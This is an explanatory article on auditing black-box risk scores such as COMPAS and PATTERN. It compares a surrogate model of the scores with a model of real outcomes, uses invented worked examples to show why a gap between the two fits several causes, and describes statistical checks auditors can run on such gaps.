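# Why a gap between a surrogate model and an outcome model does not reveal its own cause, and how auditors can test the explanations

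## The two models an auditor compares

Lenders, courts and police forces use scoring models, which are programs that take facts about a person and return a score for how likely an event is, such as an unpaid loan or a new arrest. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that their owners keep the formula secret and outsiders see only the scores. An auditor who wants to know how such a model treats young people, for example, can build a surrogate that imitates its scores. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) defines a surrogate as an interpretable model that approximates a complex one. If the auditor also knows what later happened to the people in the records, they can build a second interpretable model, the outcome model, to predict those events from the same facts, and then look for places where the two models differ.

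Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, made this comparison for COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. Their imitation of COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk. Their model of real re-offending gave the youngest people the highest risk of anyone. Between the ages of 20 and 70 the two models were nearly the same. What caused the difference at 18? COMPAS may really go easy on teenagers. Or something in the auditors' records, or in their own two models, may have produced the difference, and the plot would look the same either way. (Even "18" needs care. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, points out that the ages in the underlying file are ages in April 2016, while the scoring took place in 2013 and 2014. Anyone who appears there as 18 was younger when COMPAS scored them.)

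### What the auditor has to work with

The audit data are the records the auditor has. Each record contains some inputs (age, sex, number of earlier offences), the black-box model's score, and the real outcome, such as whether the police arrested the person again within two years.

Tan and colleagues designed their method for auditors who have only the audit data. These auditors cannot query the black-box model by submitting an invented defendant's details and reading the score. They do not know which records the model was trained on, so the audit data may describe a different population. The audit data may also lack inputs that the model uses. Auditors of COMPAS face all three problems. The news organisation ProPublica got its COMPAS data through a public-records request to Broward County, Florida, not from the company that makes the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy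 and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, count 137 questionnaire variables behind COMPAS. The audit by Tan, Caruana and colleagues had six inputs, according to *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier version of their study.

Outsiders often get less than this. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, describe a Dutch investigation of a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits whose investigators had only summary tables of past decisions by gender. They found that auditors of public-sector algorithms most often had a sample of inputs and outputs but no access to the model itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give trade secrets and privacy as reasons for companies to withhold access, and note that even a query interface can let an outsider reverse-engineer features of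 a model or extract its training data. They call the dispute over access unresolved.

An auditor who can query a model can change one input and hold the rest constant. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, made this possible for the language model GPT-6 Astra by giving it a tool that returned a clinical model's prediction for any made-up patient. An auditor with a fixed file has only the combinations of inputs found in real people.

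### Training the pair

The "distill" in Distill-and-Compare refers to model distillation, which compresses a large model (the teacher) by training a small one (the student) on its outputs. Here the black-box model is the teacher. The audit data already contain its outputs, so the auditor does not need to run it.

First the auditor trains the mimic model, a readable model of the scores, by making the mean squared error as small as possible:

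(1/T) Σ (S(xₜ) − Ŝ(xₜ))²

T is the number of records, xₜ the inputs in record t, S the black-box score and Ŝ the mimic model's estimate of that score. This step does not use the real outcomes.

Then the auditor trains the outcome model on the same records, this time ignoring the scores. An outcome is a yes or a no, with O = 1 or 0, and the model returns a probability P of a yes. The auditor minimises the log loss:

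−(1/T) Σ [O(xₜ) log P(xₜ) + (1 − O(xₜ)) log(1 − P(xₜ))]

Log loss rises steeply for confident mistakes. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. (Tan and colleagues print the formula without the leading minus sign, which makes it a quantity to maximise.)

The two models otherwise use the same records, inputs and type of model. The inputs include race and sex even when the black-box model's makers say they leave them out, because Tan and colleagues want to see whether the scores vary with race and sex anyway.

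### Reading a generalised additive model

Both models are generalised additive models, or GAMs. A GAM adds up one curve per input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the prediction, and the link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. In the mimic model, g leaves the prediction unchanged, so the sum is the predicted score. In the outcome model, g converts a probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). The intercept h₀ is the starting value for everyone.

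Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) explain in *InterpretML* that each hᵢ works as a lookup table. To get a prediction for a 30-year-old with two earlier offences, the program finds the entry for 30 in the age table and the entry for 2 in the offences table, and adds both to the intercept. An input curve plots one of these tables, with the input's values on the horizontal axis and their contributions on the vertical axis. In Nori and colleagues' example, the age curve rises between ages 20 and 50, so the prediction rises with age over that range if the other inputs stay the same. An input that the model ignores has a flat curve at zero. Software commonly centres each curve to average zero, so the intercept is the model's average output, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) notes for one widely used kind of GAM.

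Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Adding one unit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. It raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 5% only to about 12.5%.

An interaction is a table, with one input along each side, of the effects that the two inputs' separate curves cannot represent. In the earlier version of the COMPAS audit, the interaction between sex and number of earlier offences was nearly flat for men. It lowered the risk for women with few earlier offences and raised it for those with more than ten or twenty. Tan and colleagues suspect that the curve for earlier offences mostly fits men, who make up most of the data, and that the interaction corrects it for women.

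### Why two GAMs subtract and two forests do not

The gap at a given value of an input is the mimic model's contribution minus the outcome model's. In an invented example, the mimic model's contribution at age 18 is −0.6 and the outcome model's is +0.8. The gap is −1.4, so being 18 counts for less risk in the scores than in the outcomes. Before subtracting, the auditor has to convert score points and log-odds to a common scale, which may require calibration. A confidence interval then helps to distinguish the gap from noise.

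*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that effects can move between a model's single-input curves and its interactions without changing any prediction. For example, a model with two yes/no inputs that returns 1 when both are yes and 0 otherwise can be written with two flat curves and a single interaction entry of 1. A reader of this version would conclude that neither input matters by itself. If all four combinations are equally common, the same model can also be written with an intercept of 0.25, two curves that each run from −0.25 to +0.25, and interaction entries of plus or minus 0.25. If the mimic model follows one convention and the outcome model the other, subtracting their curves produces a gap even when their predictions are identical. The paper's method moves as much as possible out of the interactions and into the single-input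 curves, which makes the split unique for a given distribution of the data.

Random forests have no per-input curves to subtract. A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree reaches its answer through a chain of splits, such as under 25, then more than three offences, then male. The effect of age in one branch depends on the splits above it, so no part of the forest isolates the effect of age. An auditor could subtract the predictions of two forests record by record, but the resulting function would also be unreadable and need its own surrogate. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) takes roughly that approach. Its method labels each record by whether two models agree, fits a decision tree to the labels, and turns the branches into rules for where the models differ. Unlike subtracting two GAMs, this does not divide the disagreement among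 the inputs.

Linear models are as easy to subtract from each other as GAMs, but they allow each numerical input only one slope. When Tan and colleagues tried logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the difference between the two models on age disappeared because a single slope had to cover every age from 18 up.

### The four scoring models

Tan and colleagues applied the procedure to four scores.

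- COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk of re-offending, and the audit data cover 6,172 people from ProPublica's Broward County file.
- The Chicago Police Department's "Strategic Subject" list scores people for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, and the department released 16 inputs while stating that its model uses only eight.
- Lending Club, an online peer-to-peer lender, grades loans from A1 to G5, and the audit data are loans from 2007 to 2011 that have since matured, so that the auditors know which borrowers defaulted.
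- The Stop-and-Frisk score rates the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, using a three-item points rule that Goel, Rao and Shroff had published, so here the auditors knew the formula in advance.

### Why a gap should mean something

The black-box model is built to predict the outcome. If it still does so accurately in the audit data, a model of its scores and a model of the outcomes should be similar. The two models share the same form, records and inputs but differ in what they predict, so Tan and colleagues expect a gap between their curves to reflect a difference between the scores and the outcomes. In COMPAS, the two curves for number of earlier offences nearly match, and they think this makes it more credible that the mimic model is faithful and that its gaps elsewhere are real. This support is modest, because a mimic model can get one input right and another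 wrong.

A gap between the surrogate model and the outcome model is better evidence about the black-box model when the surrogate closely tracks the black-box model's scores, the outcome model predicts well, and the audit data include the key inputs. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree.

Fidelity is how closely the mimic model reproduces the scores. For COMPAS, the mimic model was a GAM with a root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, of 2.01 points on the 1–10 scale. Giving everybody the average score would produce an error of 2.8, the standard deviation of the scores, so the GAM accounts for only about half of the variance. A random forest did no better, with an error of 2.02. In Liu and Yang's experiment, where the auditor could query the clinical models and had the full list of inputs, the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variance in the models' log-odds on average.

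AUC measures the outcome model's performance. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person who re-offended above a random person who did not (0.5 is a coin flip). The COMPAS outcome model reached 0.74, against 0.73 for a random forest, so the readable form did not lower AUC there. A readable model can score slightly lower than a black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a GAM fitted directly to the outcomes.

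A middling AUC for the outcome model is less worrying than middling fidelity for the mimic model. Whether someone re-offends is partly chance, so an outcome model can have the right curves and still rank people poorly. A computer program produces COMPAS scores, and Rudin and colleagues remark that the scores should contain no noise apart from some typos. A typical error of two points therefore suggests that the mimic model lacks something, perhaps an input or the right functional form, and the dip at age 18 comes from that same model. Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for their gaps but write that they cannot settle on one without further investigation.

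## Why one gap fits several causes

Tan and colleagues give four explanations for the gaps they found in COMPAS.

- Some kinds of people may be rare in the records. In the COMPAS file only 3% of people are between 18 and 20, 0.5% are over 70 and 19% are women, so a model has little to learn from in those regions. The shortage could be in the auditor's file, in the data the developer trained on, or in both.
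- The black-box model may have a simpler or more complex form than the outcome model. When Tan and colleagues allowed interactions, they found strong ones between very young age and sex, charge degree and length of stay. If COMPAS handles interactions badly, it may have to lower the risk of all very young people to make up for it.
- The developer may have kept the model simple on purpose for some values. Above age 70 the outcome model has a much wider confidence interval than the mimic model, as one would expect if the developer did not let the score follow a few erratic cases.
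- The black-box model may use inputs that the audit data lack and that interact with the inputs they contain.

The list ends with "and so on", and elsewhere in the paper Tan and colleagues discuss faulty outcome records and errors in the audit itself as two more possible causes.

They warn that the outcome data on re-offending may reflect historical discrimination against African Americans. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an arrest record reflects surveillance, detection and recording as well as the offence. PATTERN, the US Federal Bureau of Prisons' score for the risk that a prisoner re-offends after release, has this problem because it counts rearrests. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the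 Bureau is working on a version of the outcome that counts reconvictions, which might remove part of the racial difference in PATTERN's predictions.

An auditor's own choices can produce a gap. One is whether to calibrate the score. The outcome rate hardly changes with the Chicago police score below 350 points but climbs steeply above that, so an auditor who skipped calibration could get gaps from the scale alone. Another is which readable model to use. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of GAM to predict re-offending from the COMPAS records. Two versions of one tree-based method came within 0.5% of each other in loss. The version that improves each input's curve in turn found an effect of race. The other, greedy version always improves whichever curve reduces the error most, and its race curve was almost flat. Chang and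 colleagues think that stronger inputs correlated with race had absorbed the effect. If an auditor used the greedy version for both the mimic and the outcome model, a small difference in the data could produce a race effect in one and none in the other.

Correlated inputs cause this problem for GAMs in general. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of average rooms and average bedrooms, which have a correlation above 0.8. Adding a function of rooms to the first curve and subtracting the matching function of bedrooms from the second barely changes the predictions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) notes that this can also happen when the relationship between inputs is nonlinear. The type of mimic model matters too. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues found that people can contest an explanation of a proprietary system by building a different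 mimic model of it.

### The gap as a sum

Suppose a black-box model uses an input the auditor can see, such as an age band, and the answer to a yes-or-no question the auditor cannot see. Let b(x) be the score when the visible input is x and the hidden answer is no, and let h(x) be the average amount the hidden question adds to the score across everyone at x. The average score at x is then b(x) + h(x).

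The mimic model estimates this average with two kinds of error. Its misfit, mₛ(x), is the error that would remain with unlimited records because the readable form cannot follow the scores. Its sampling noise, eₛ(x), comes from having a limited number of people. The outcome model estimates the recorded outcome rate r(x), with a misfit mₒ(x) and noise eₒ(x) of its own. Subtracting one from the other gives

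gap(x) = [b(x) − r(x)] + h(x) + [mₛ(x) − mₒ(x)] + [eₛ(x) − eₒ(x)]

The first bracket is the real difference between the score and the outcome, which is what the auditor wants to know about. (It depends on the choice of "no" as the baseline answer. Choosing "yes" would move some of the gap from h into b.)

The auditor observes only the left-hand side of the equation, the gap. A gap of +0.10 could be a real difference of 0.10 with every other term at zero. It could also be a real difference of −0.15 plus 0.25 from the hidden question, in which case the gap makes the score look too high even though it is too low apart from that question. Or there could be no real difference, with 0.06 of misfit and 0.04 of noise. Because one equation cannot determine this many unknowns, the auditor needs separate evidence on each term, such as a confidence interval for the noise.

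Errors in the outcome records carry over into r(x) and can't be detected from r(x) alone. Suppose 40% of a group re-offend and the police catch three in four of them. The recorded rate is then 0.30, so a perfectly accurate score of 0.40 has a gap of +0.10. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in epidemiology, where a given number of recorded cases can come from few infections that doctors mostly detected or many that they mostly missed.

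### Four worlds with the same curves

In an invented example, a score uses age in three bands, with the same number of people in each. The audit adds no meaningful error of its own, because the auditor has enough records to make sampling noise negligible and both readable models have a free value for each band, which prevents misfit. The outcome records are also correct.

| | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
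| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean score | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Gap | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The rates and the scores both average 0.40 over the three bands, so centring the curves would not change the gaps. The gaps do not show where the scores came from.

In World A, the developer used a flexible model, with a free value for each band, but had only 20 people per band to train it on. In the three bands, 11, 8 and 5 people re-offended. The estimated rates differ from the true rates through ordinary luck, since each is within one standard error of the true rate (about 0.10 or 0.11 with 20 people).

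In World B, the developer chose the age effect instead of fitting it. They started at 0.55 and made each older band score 0.15 less.

In World C, the developer had plenty of data and fitted a straight line by least squares. With the bands numbered 1, 2 and 3, the slope is (0.30 − 0.60)/2 = −0.15, and the line passes through the average rate of 0.40 in the middle band. A straight line cannot match the true rates, which fall steeply and then level off, so it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

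In World D, the score includes a question that is missing from the audit data. A yes adds 0.50 to the score. In the youngest and oldest bands, 20% of people answer yes, compared with 50% in the middle band. Among people of the same age, the answer is unrelated to re-offending. Without the question, the scores would be 0.45 in the youngest band and 0.15 in the other two.

| | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
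| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 11/20 = 0.55 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| World B | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| World C | 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| World D | 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.55 | 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

A mimic model that minimises squared error settles on the mean score in each band, and the outcome model settles on the outcome rate. Both curves, and therefore the gap, are exactly the same in all four worlds. (This holds on the probability scale. If the auditor converted each person's score to log-odds before fitting, World D would average out differently.)

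Each world calls for a different response. The developer in World A should train on more people, and the one in World C needs a more flexible model. In World B, the auditor has to challenge someone's decision. In World D, the question needs examining, because it is hidden and adds 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10 across the bands to a real difference of −0.15 in each.

The textbook formula for omitted variables would find nothing wrong with the age slope in World D. Mukundan and colleagues give it as

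b₁ − β₁ = β₂ Cov(X₁, X₂)/Var(X₁)

Here b₁ is the slope on the visible input X₁ when the model leaves out X₂, and β₁ and β₂ are the slopes on X₁ and X₂ when it includes both. In World D, the same share of people answer yes in the youngest and oldest age bands, so the covariance between age band and answer is zero, and the slope is −0.15 whether or not the model includes the question. A GAM doesn't fit a single slope, so leaving out the question adds a separate portion of the 0.50 to each band's estimate and changes the shape of the curve.

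An auditor who used straight-line models would see no gap in any of the four worlds. The best-fitting line for outcome rates of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30 gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, and the line fitted to the scores gives the same values. The outcome model's misfit exactly cancels the real difference between scores and outcomes, so the lack of a gap does not prove that they match.

### Two levels of ambiguity

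The curves for World D look like those for the other worlds, but the individual records differ. In World D, everyone in the youngest band has a score of either 0.45 or 0.95, and everyone in the other two bands has either 0.15 or 0.65. In Worlds A, B and C, people in the same band all have the same score. The mimic model's fidelity also differs. Its error is zero in A, B and C, but in D it has a root mean squared error of 0.22 and accounts for only 24% of the variance in the scores.

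The first level of ambiguity comes from summarising the data, and the auditor can remove it by examining the individual rows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the more general point that, if some explanation fits exactly, asking fewer questions of a system can enlarge the set of explanations that fit but never shrink it. The choice of question also matters. Tan and colleagues' test for missing inputs, which checks whether the two models' errors are correlated, would not detect World D, because the hidden answer does not help to predict outcomes.

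In real files, two different scores for the same visible inputs can come from clerical errors as well as from a hidden question. Prison staff used to fill in PATTERN by hand. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), more than 20% of prisoners had a recorded risk level that differed from the one a computer program calculated for them. The Bureau's researchers found mismatches even on simple items, though more often on complicated ones such as incident reports. Because staff had entered only the final level into the computer, the researchers had to collect paper forms to see where the scores differed. In World D, the constant gap of 0.50 between the two scores in every band would suggest a hidden question rather than clerical errors, but a file with more inputs may not show such a regular pattern.

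The second level of ambiguity is between Worlds A, B and C. The rows cannot resolve it, because all three files contain the same ages, scores and outcomes, so any calculation gives the same result on each. Query access would not help either, since the score for each age band is the same in all three worlds.

Mukundan and colleagues write this kind of problem as

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

In the example, o stands for everything in the audit data and z for the way the developer arrived at the score. The auditor can learn p(o), the distribution of the records, as precisely as they like. The other factor, q, is the probability of each possible z given those records, and changing it does not change p(o). Resolving this ambiguity therefore takes a new kind of evidence, rather than more records of the same kind, or an assumption that the auditor can justify on other grounds. *Causal Humility* (2026)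 uses the term epistemic underdetermination for cases where the evidence does not single out one account, and treats it as broader than ordinary statistical uncertainty.

An auditor might still find World A less believable, because samples of 20 people seldom produce evenly spaced rates. That is a reasonable argument to use, along with prior odds, when ranking the worlds. But it does not rule out World A, and collecting more rows would not strengthen the argument. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of picking one, until there is other evidence.

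The developer has the evidence that would distinguish A, B and C, which could be the size of the training sample, the design notes or the fitting code. A later version of the score, retrained on many more people, would also help, because the curve should move towards the outcome rates in World A but would stay where it is in World C.

PATTERN's age points are a real example of this ambiguity. On the Bureau of Prisons' *Male PATTERN Risk Scoring* form, a man over 60 gets no points for age towards his general risk score, and younger men get 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35. The steps are equal although the age bands differ in width (one runs from 26 to 29 and the next from 30 to 40). From the form alone, this looks like World B. The explanation is in a footnote to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The developers numbered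 the six age bands from 0 to 5 and put that number into a regression, which returned a single coefficient of 0.07. They then gave each band 7 points times its number. So PATTERN is closer to World C, but it has some of World B in it, because the developers chose to number the bands that way, which forced the steps to be equal.

The same review identified causes outside Tan and colleagues' four. Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, the consultants who did it, found that the development data recorded prisoners as having completed programmes when they had only taken part, and counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme. When they refitted the model with corrected data, 37 of the 60 item weights changed. They also found that the points for criminal history on the women's violence scale mistakenly ran from 0 to 20 in steps of 4 instead of from 0 to 10 in steps of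 2. An auditor who saw only scores and outcomes could have noticed that the criminal-history curve was too steep and attributed it to thin data, a rigid formula or a cautious developer.

### What more records and a better mimic would change

More records or a more faithful mimic model would not reveal the cause of the gap in Worlds A, B and C. The auditor already has all the records they could want, and the mimic model already reproduces every score exactly.

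The audit's sampling noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records. At an outcome rate of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.046 with 100 people in a band and 0.0046 with 10,000. A gap of 0.10 is about two standard errors in the smaller file and more than twenty in the larger one, so with the larger file the auditor can be very sure that the gap exists.

A larger audit file measures noise from the developer's training data more precisely but does not remove it. In World A, the bad luck of those 20 people per band is now part of the scoring formula, so in the sum it belongs to b(x), the score itself.

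Misfit shrinks when the auditor uses a more flexible readable model, such as one with interactions. Adding records does not remove misfit, but it lets the auditor use a more flexible model without picking up as much noise.

The effect of a hidden input does not shrink with either. In World D, the best possible prediction of a score from age alone is the mean score in the age band. The mimic model already returns that mean, so the auditor needs the missing column to do better.

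Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, worked out a similar sum for a related question, why a model makes more errors for one group than for another. They split the difference in error between groups 0 and 1 into three parts:

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

V is variance, the error that comes from having one particular training sample. B is bias, the error from a model form that cannot follow the pattern. N is what Chen and colleagues call noise, the unpredictability that remains for any model with the same inputs, which they treat as the effect of unmeasured variables. They assume that error falls with the number of training records n along a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, and such curves fitted each group's errors well in their experiments. The first term goes to zero as n grows. The constant δ remains, and it includes the effect of unmeasured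 variables and any bias that more data cannot remove. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend more samples for a difference in variance, a different model for a difference in bias, and new variables for a difference in noise.

COMPAS seems to be on the flat part of such a curve. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people in ProPublica's data who had COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, and added them to the mimic model's training data. Its typical error fell only from 2.0 points to 1.98. When they cut the training data to 1,000 people, the error rose only to 2.1. They conclude that missing inputs are a more pressing problem for COMPAS than a shortage of records. The experiment tested only the mimic model, though. Without outcomes, the extra 3,000 people could not make the outcome model's estimates for 18-year-olds any more certain.

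## Checking that the audit did not create the gap

The misfit and sampling noise in the gap come from the auditor's own models. Subtracting models that are on different scales can distort the gap further. An auditor can check for these errors with the audit data alone, so it makes sense to do so before investigating the black-box model.

### Noise in the two curves

The mimic model and the outcome model train on the same people, so their errors are related. Suppose the file happens to contain an unusually high-risk group of 19-year-olds, with high scores and many new arrests. Both curves rise at 19, and part of the accident cancels when the auditor subtracts. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate an interval for the gap itself. If s(x) is the mimic model's contribution at input value x, and o(x) the outcome model's, the 95% interval is

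mean of [s(x) − o(x)] ± 1.96 √(Var s(x) + Var o(x) − 2 Cov(s(x), o(x)))

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two estimates rise and fall together. For example, if s(x) has a standard error of 0.10, o(x) has one of 0.20, and the covariance is 0.01, the interval is the gap plus or minus 0.34. Without the covariance term, it would be plus or minus 0.44, and the auditor would dismiss a gap of 0.40 as noise.

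Comparing the two curves' separate intervals by eye is even worse. In the same case, those intervals overlap until the gap reaches 0.59. Tan and colleagues describe several of their COMPAS curves as agreeing where the intervals overlap, but overlap doesn't show that two curves agree.

No simple formula gives the variance of a curve made of boosted trees, so Tan and colleagues estimate it by refitting the models many times, with a method called the bootstrap-of-little-bags. They set aside a random 15% of the records as a test set. They split the other 85% at random into a training set (70% of all records) and a validation set (15%), and train both models. They repeat this inner split L times, then draw a new outer 85% and start again, K times in all. Averaging the L curves from one outer sample removes most of the variation due to the inner splits. The spread of the K averages then gives the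 variance:

Var s(x) = (1/K) Σₖ (s̄ₖ(x) − s̄(x))²

Here s̄ₖ is the average curve from outer sample k and s̄ is the average of all K × L curves.

This estimate seems to understate the noise at the split sizes Tan and colleagues give as an example, although they call it conservative, meaning that it overstates the noise. Any two outer samples of 85% share most of their records, so their averages differ less than averages from two fresh files would. A plain mean of n records with variance σ² has a true sampling variance of σ²/n, but the means of random 85% samples from one file have a variance of only (σ²/0.85n)(1 − 0.85), or about 0.18σ²/n. This would make the intervals about 2.4 times too narrow. Even with a single inner split per outer sample, the variance rises only to 0.43σ²/n. Outer samples of half the records would give the right variance, because (1/0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 1. Boosted trees are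 not plain means, so the factor for a real audit could be different.

Simulations with a related method also produced intervals that were too narrow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang et al., 2026) tested ordinary bootstrap intervals for a boosted GAM, using 250 resamples, on simulated datasets of 1,000 records drawn from known additive formulas. The nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 29% of the time with five inputs and 51% of the time with twenty. The paper's own method averages the trees instead of adding them up, which leads to a formula for the variance. Its intervals were five to seven times as wide and contained the truth about 95% of the time.

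These figures are for the ordinary bootstrap and for the model as a whole, so they do not measure the error in the COMPAS intervals. The new method would suit the mimic model but not the outcome model, because Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work. An auditor can instead treat the fitted outcome model as the truth, draw artificial outcomes from its probabilities, refit, and count how often the intervals contain the curve that generated the data. If that share is far below 95%, the intervals need widening.

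An auditor who checks enough intervals will find false gaps even if the intervals are correct. Tan and colleagues' intervals are pointwise, so the 95% applies to each age separately. If none of the 53 ages from 18 to 70 had a real gap, the intervals would still exclude zero at two or three of them on average. These false gaps tend to come in runs because neighbouring ages share splits in the trees, and a run looks more convincing than one odd point.

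The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of values examined. For 53 ages, this replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.31. Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the gaps at neighbouring values move together, which a uniform interval takes into account. For each outer sample, the auditor records the largest distance across all ages between that sample's gap and the average gap, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces 1.96. This method needs at least a few hundred outer samples, and it has to cover every input the auditor scanned, not just the one that looked interesting.

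If the corrected gap cannot be distinguished from zero, auditors do not need to explain it yet. The gap may still be real, because a sample that is too small can also produce a wide interval around zero.

### Putting the scores on the outcome's scale

To subtract one curve from the other, the auditor needs each score point to correspond to the same change in log-odds across the scale. This is roughly true for COMPAS and Stop-and-Frisk, where the log-odds of the outcome rise almost linearly with the score, so Tan and colleagues used the raw scores.

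The Chicago police score has a flat stretch below 350, where the log-odds of the outcome barely change as the score rises. If one input moves people from 150 to 250 and another moves people from 400 to 500, a mimic model of the raw scores gives both inputs an effect of 100 points. The outcome model gives the first input almost no effect and the second a large one. No single conversion rate between points and log-odds can fit both inputs, so at least one will show a gap.

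When the relationship between the score and the log-odds of the outcome is not a straight line, Tan and colleagues convert each score to log-odds using a fitted curve that never falls as the score rises. They then train the mimic model on the converted scores, as they did for Chicago and Lending Club. They suggest two innocent reasons for a nonlinear relationship. The score may have been accurate in the developer's data but not in the audit data, which come from a different population. Or the developer may have compressed the unimportant part of the scale to spread out the rest.

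The score may also need rescaling because it is wrong. Rescaling assumes that scores should be monotonic (a higher score means a higher risk) and calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, and for many scores it is. But if the black-box model's scores violate it, the auditor corrects them before auditing them. A score that gives people a 40% risk when 20% of them re-offend becomes 20%. If re-offending falls as scores rise over some range, a rescaling curve that can never fall will flatten that decline.

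In Worlds A, B and C, the invented cases with three age bands, rescaling would remove the whole gap. Each band has a different score (0.55 for the youngest, 0.40 for the middle and 0.25 for the oldest), so rescaling would convert the scores to the bands' true rates of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30. The auditor would then find no gap, even though the original score overstates the middle band's risk by 0.10.

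Rescaling does preserve differences between people who have the same score. Suppose equal numbers of young and old people score 300, and 10% of the young and 30% of the old are later involved in a shooting. Rescaling assigns everyone at 300 a risk of 20%, which is still too high for the young and too low for the old. Rescaling is most likely to remove a fault when the input in question largely determines the score, as age does in those three worlds.

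The auditor should first plot the outcome rate against the score and, if the plot is not straight, run the comparison with and without rescaling. A gap that appears both ways is unlikely to come from the scale. If the gap disappears after rescaling, the conversion curve is evidence, but its interpretation depends on how people use the score. For example, if the curve is flat between 100 and 300 but officers treat somebody at 300 as more dangerous than somebody at 100, the auditor should report the flat stretch as a fault. Because the conversion is estimated from the outcomes, the auditor also has to refit it in every bag, or the intervals will leave out its uncertainty.

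### Trying other fitting algorithms

Chang and colleagues, whose two versions of one tree-based method gave different results for race in the COMPAS records, ran a much wider comparison. They fitted GAMs in nine ways to ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The smallest dataset covered 457 heart patients, and the largest held 284,807 records for fraud detection. They used 70% of the records for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and repeated the process five times.

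On COMPAS, six of the nine methods reached an AUC between 0.742 and 0.745, and each one's AUC varied by about 0.015 between splits, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one of the six to another. Yet a spline, which fits smooth curves, found a strong effect of race, while the greedy tree method did not. In the spline model, risk also rose steeply with length of stay, but it stayed flat in FLAM, a method that penalises every change between neighbouring values.

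Chang and colleagues call a method sparse if it relies on few inputs, as the greedy version does. They compared it with the cyclic version to check for whom sparsity makes predictions less accurate. The table gives the average log loss on the COMPAS records, where lower is better.

| Group | People | Cyclic | Greedy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
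| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
| Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | 0.569 | +0.82% |

Removing the race column from the cyclic version raised the loss for Asian defendants by almost as much, 6.08%, and the overall loss by only 0.10%. So the missing race effect may explain the greedy version's higher loss for that group. But a test set with 15% of the records contains about five Asian defendants, so one or two people could account for much of the figure. For Native Americans, the change goes the other way. The difference was larger in census data on the incomes of 32,561 people, where the greedy version did 19% worse for the 271 people in the "Other" category. But it also did 5% worse overall, so the two versions were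 not equally accurate to begin with.

All of these models predicted outcomes, so the study does not measure how much a gap would change from one algorithm to the next. A distortion that affects the mimic model and the outcome model equally would cancel out of the gap. To find out how much the gap changes, the auditor can repeat the comparison with several algorithms, using the same one for both models each time, and keep only the gaps whose direction and rough size stay similar.

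Choosing algorithms with different weaknesses helps auditors spot artefacts. Chang and colleagues found that splines miss sharp jumps and extrapolate too confidently where there are few records, while tree methods can produce false jumps. When they generated data from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree methods still put an abrupt jump at 225. A jump at one age that only the tree methods find may therefore be an artefact, but it could also be a real one that the spline smoothed over.

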